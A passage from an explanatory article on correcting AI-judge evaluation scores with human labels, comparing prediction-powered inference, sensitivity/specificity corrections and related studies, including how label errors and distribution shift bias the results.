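[*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*] × [1 − *r*² × *n*/(*n* + *m*)], where *r*² = *t*(1 − *t*)(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For A, *r*² is 0.385 and the variance is 0.00087, so the interval is ±5.8 points. People would have to label about 276 answers to get the same precision without the judge, so the 500 verdicts add as much precision as 76 more human labels would. In practice, testers have to estimate λ from the same labels, which adds some uncertainty when there are few labels.

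Even the tuned method wouldn't show which assistant is better. With 200 labelled answers and 500 verdicts per assistant, B's corrected lead of 5 points has a margin of error of about 7.9 points if the errors in the two assistants' estimates are unrelated. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 500 labels and 1,250 verdicts per assistant. Grading both assistants on the same prompts would probably also reduce it.

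### How many human labels can a judge save?

As the number of verdicts grows, the variance of the tuned estimate falls towards *t*(1 − *t*)(1 − *r*²)/*m*. The judge can therefore save at most a fraction *r*² of the human labels, or 39% for A and 49% for B. Chen and colleagues show that, for accept-or-reject verdicts and large samples, no standard estimator using the same data is more precise than the tuned method, so a more sophisticated formula wouldn't raise these limits.

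The formula also sets a general limit for a judge that is no more accurate than the assistant it grades. Suppose 90% of an assistant's answers are good, so a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Rejecting a bad answer adds a correct verdict, and rejecting a good answer removes one, so if the judge rejects some answers and is still right no more than 90% of the time, at least half of its rejections must be wrong.

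The most useful judge of this kind rejects every bad answer and an equal number of good ones. If *f* is the share of bad answers, this judge has

*r*² = (1 − 2*f*) / [2(1 − *f*)],

which is always below one half. For the assistant with 10% bad answers, it is 44%. Such a judge can therefore never save more than half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. This limit matters most for a new leading model, because an older judge may be wrong about its answers as often as the model itself makes mistakes.

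The argument assumes that the judge only accepts or rejects answers, that it does better than chance, and that people label a random sample of the same assistant's answers. It doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the assistant, such as a strong model grading a weak one or a judge with reliable reference answers. It also doesn't apply if testers already know the judge's error rates, since they could then correct the score without new labels. The judge grades 82% of A's answers correctly, while only 60% of A's answers are good, so the general limit doesn't apply to A, but the saving is still only 39%.

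*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correcting a judge's score could reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate real models. Eight models graded each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, giving 56 pairs of judge and graded model. The benchmark's answer key stood in for human labels. Correcting the judge's score would have needed fewer labels than directly checking a random sample in only six of these pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images.

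Judging saved the most labels when GPT-5.5 graded the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but using it would have quadrupled the number of labels needed. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

These results understate how useful judges can be, because Choi and colleagues used the correction based on sensitivity and specificity, which is less precise than the tuned method. By their standard, the judge in the example would increase the number of labels needed for A by about half, whereas the tuned method with unlimited verdicts would reduce it by 39%. But Choi and colleagues also overstate judges' usefulness by assuming that testers can choose the ideal mix of good and bad answers to label, when testers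 don't know which answers are good until people have graded them.

The judge's own cost reduces the savings further. Using the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09 in the best of the six pairs and more than $21.55 in the worst.

Testers can also get a more accurate estimate from the same number of labels without using a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, while the usual formula gives about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Grouping therefore takes roughly a fifth fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. It works even if the stated confidence is too high, as long as it helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

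### How the methods compare

The table shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points for A and B. Each method uses 200 human-labelled answers per assistant, and all but the first also use 500 separate verdicts.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Correction using sensitivity and specificity | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 7.2 | 6.6 |
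| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The correction using sensitivity and specificity is the least precise because it divides by the judge's discrimination, which magnifies every error in the estimates. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before this correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

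Chen and colleagues compared the methods on newer Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used 10% of the votes as human labels, about 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the untuned one, and 76 to 96 with the correction using sensitivity and specificity. Two other methods, maximum likelihood and an estimator designed to have the lowest possible variance, did about as well as the tuned method, as the theory predicts.

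Without correction, the intervals for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair never contained the win rate from the human votes. Correction was therefore necessary, but the judges seem to have contributed little, since the human labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide by the usual formula.

Correcting a score can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by their Arena win rates, using human votes as the truth, and repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen labelled samples. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the right order.

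| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a correction based on few labels added noise that outweighed the bias it removed. With more labels, the correction helped. Neighbouring models in this ranking differed by at least 5.8 points, so corrected rankings would be even less reliable for models that are closer together.

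In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) address the problem of small samples by limiting the judge's possible error rates. They estimate the assistant's quality and the judge's error rates together, but keep each error rate within a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled sample. If the judge rejects 56 of 80 bad answers from A, for example, the specificity is restricted to between about 64% and 75%.

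If a range excludes the true rate, the estimate is biased. Shen and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for lower variance. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, which makes the typical error up to about 5% smaller. When they grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and set separate ranges for each group, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative, but this still makes the typical error only up to about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

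### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods estimate how the human labelers would rate the answers. For example, a rater who doesn't know that the tenant has to supply her address in writing may accept an answer that leaves this out. A judge that correctly rejects the answer then appears to be wrong, and the correction raises the assistant's score.

Choi and colleagues use the same equation for human errors as for the judge's errors. If raters accept 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, A's measured share of good answers is 65% instead of 60%, and B's is 68.8% instead of 65%. B's lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that smaller lead more precise.

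Raters can also reverse the ranking if they are more lenient towards one assistant. Suppose they accept 25% of A's bad answers because the answers sound confident, but only 10% of B's. A then scores 67% on the human labels and B about 65%. Correcting the judge's scores to match these labels perfectly would put A ahead even though B is better.

Testers can also correct for errors in the human labels if experts determine the correct labels for a smaller sample. This adds uncertainty, which testers can reduce only by having experts check more answers. To estimate the judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels, testers also have to assume that the judge and the raters make unrelated mistakes. This assumption fails if both tend to accept false claims that are stated confidently. A question with more than one defensible rating may also have no single correct label.

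### When the labelled sample doesn't match

Whether testers can reuse old labels for a new version of an assistant depends on what has changed. Suppose they labelled an earlier version of A, when only 40% of its answers were good, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. The judge would have accepted 54% of the earlier answers, an average error of 14 points. Subtracting that error from the judge's current score of 66% gives 52%, well below the true 60%. The tuned method gives about 45%, because it relies even more on the old human score.

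The correction using sensitivity and specificity still gives 60%, since it doesn't depend on how many of the labelled answers were good. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its lower precision. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both samples, which can easily be false.

A judge's error rates can depend on how hard the questions are. In the earlier invented example, the judge accepted 10% of the wrong answers to questions it could answer and 70% of the wrong answers to questions it couldn't. It accepted 79.2% of all 500 answers, although only 72% were correct. If people label only answers to the easier questions, which the judge could answer, they will find a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected score will then be 79.1%, which removes almost none of the error. A random sample of all the answers would give the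 right rates on average.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and then combining the corrected results. This can help if the groups capture what affects the judge, but each group needs enough labels. Reweighting can adjust for a known difference in the mix of prompts, but only if people have labelled some answers of every kind.

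Tuning an assistant to a judge can make old labels misleading even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose training A on the judge's verdicts leads the judge to accept more of A's bad answers. A's true quality stays at 60%, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so A's acceptance rate rises from 66% to 70%. With the old error rates, the corrected score is (0.70 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 66.7%, a false gain of almost 7 points. Only new labels on the new version's answers would reveal the error.
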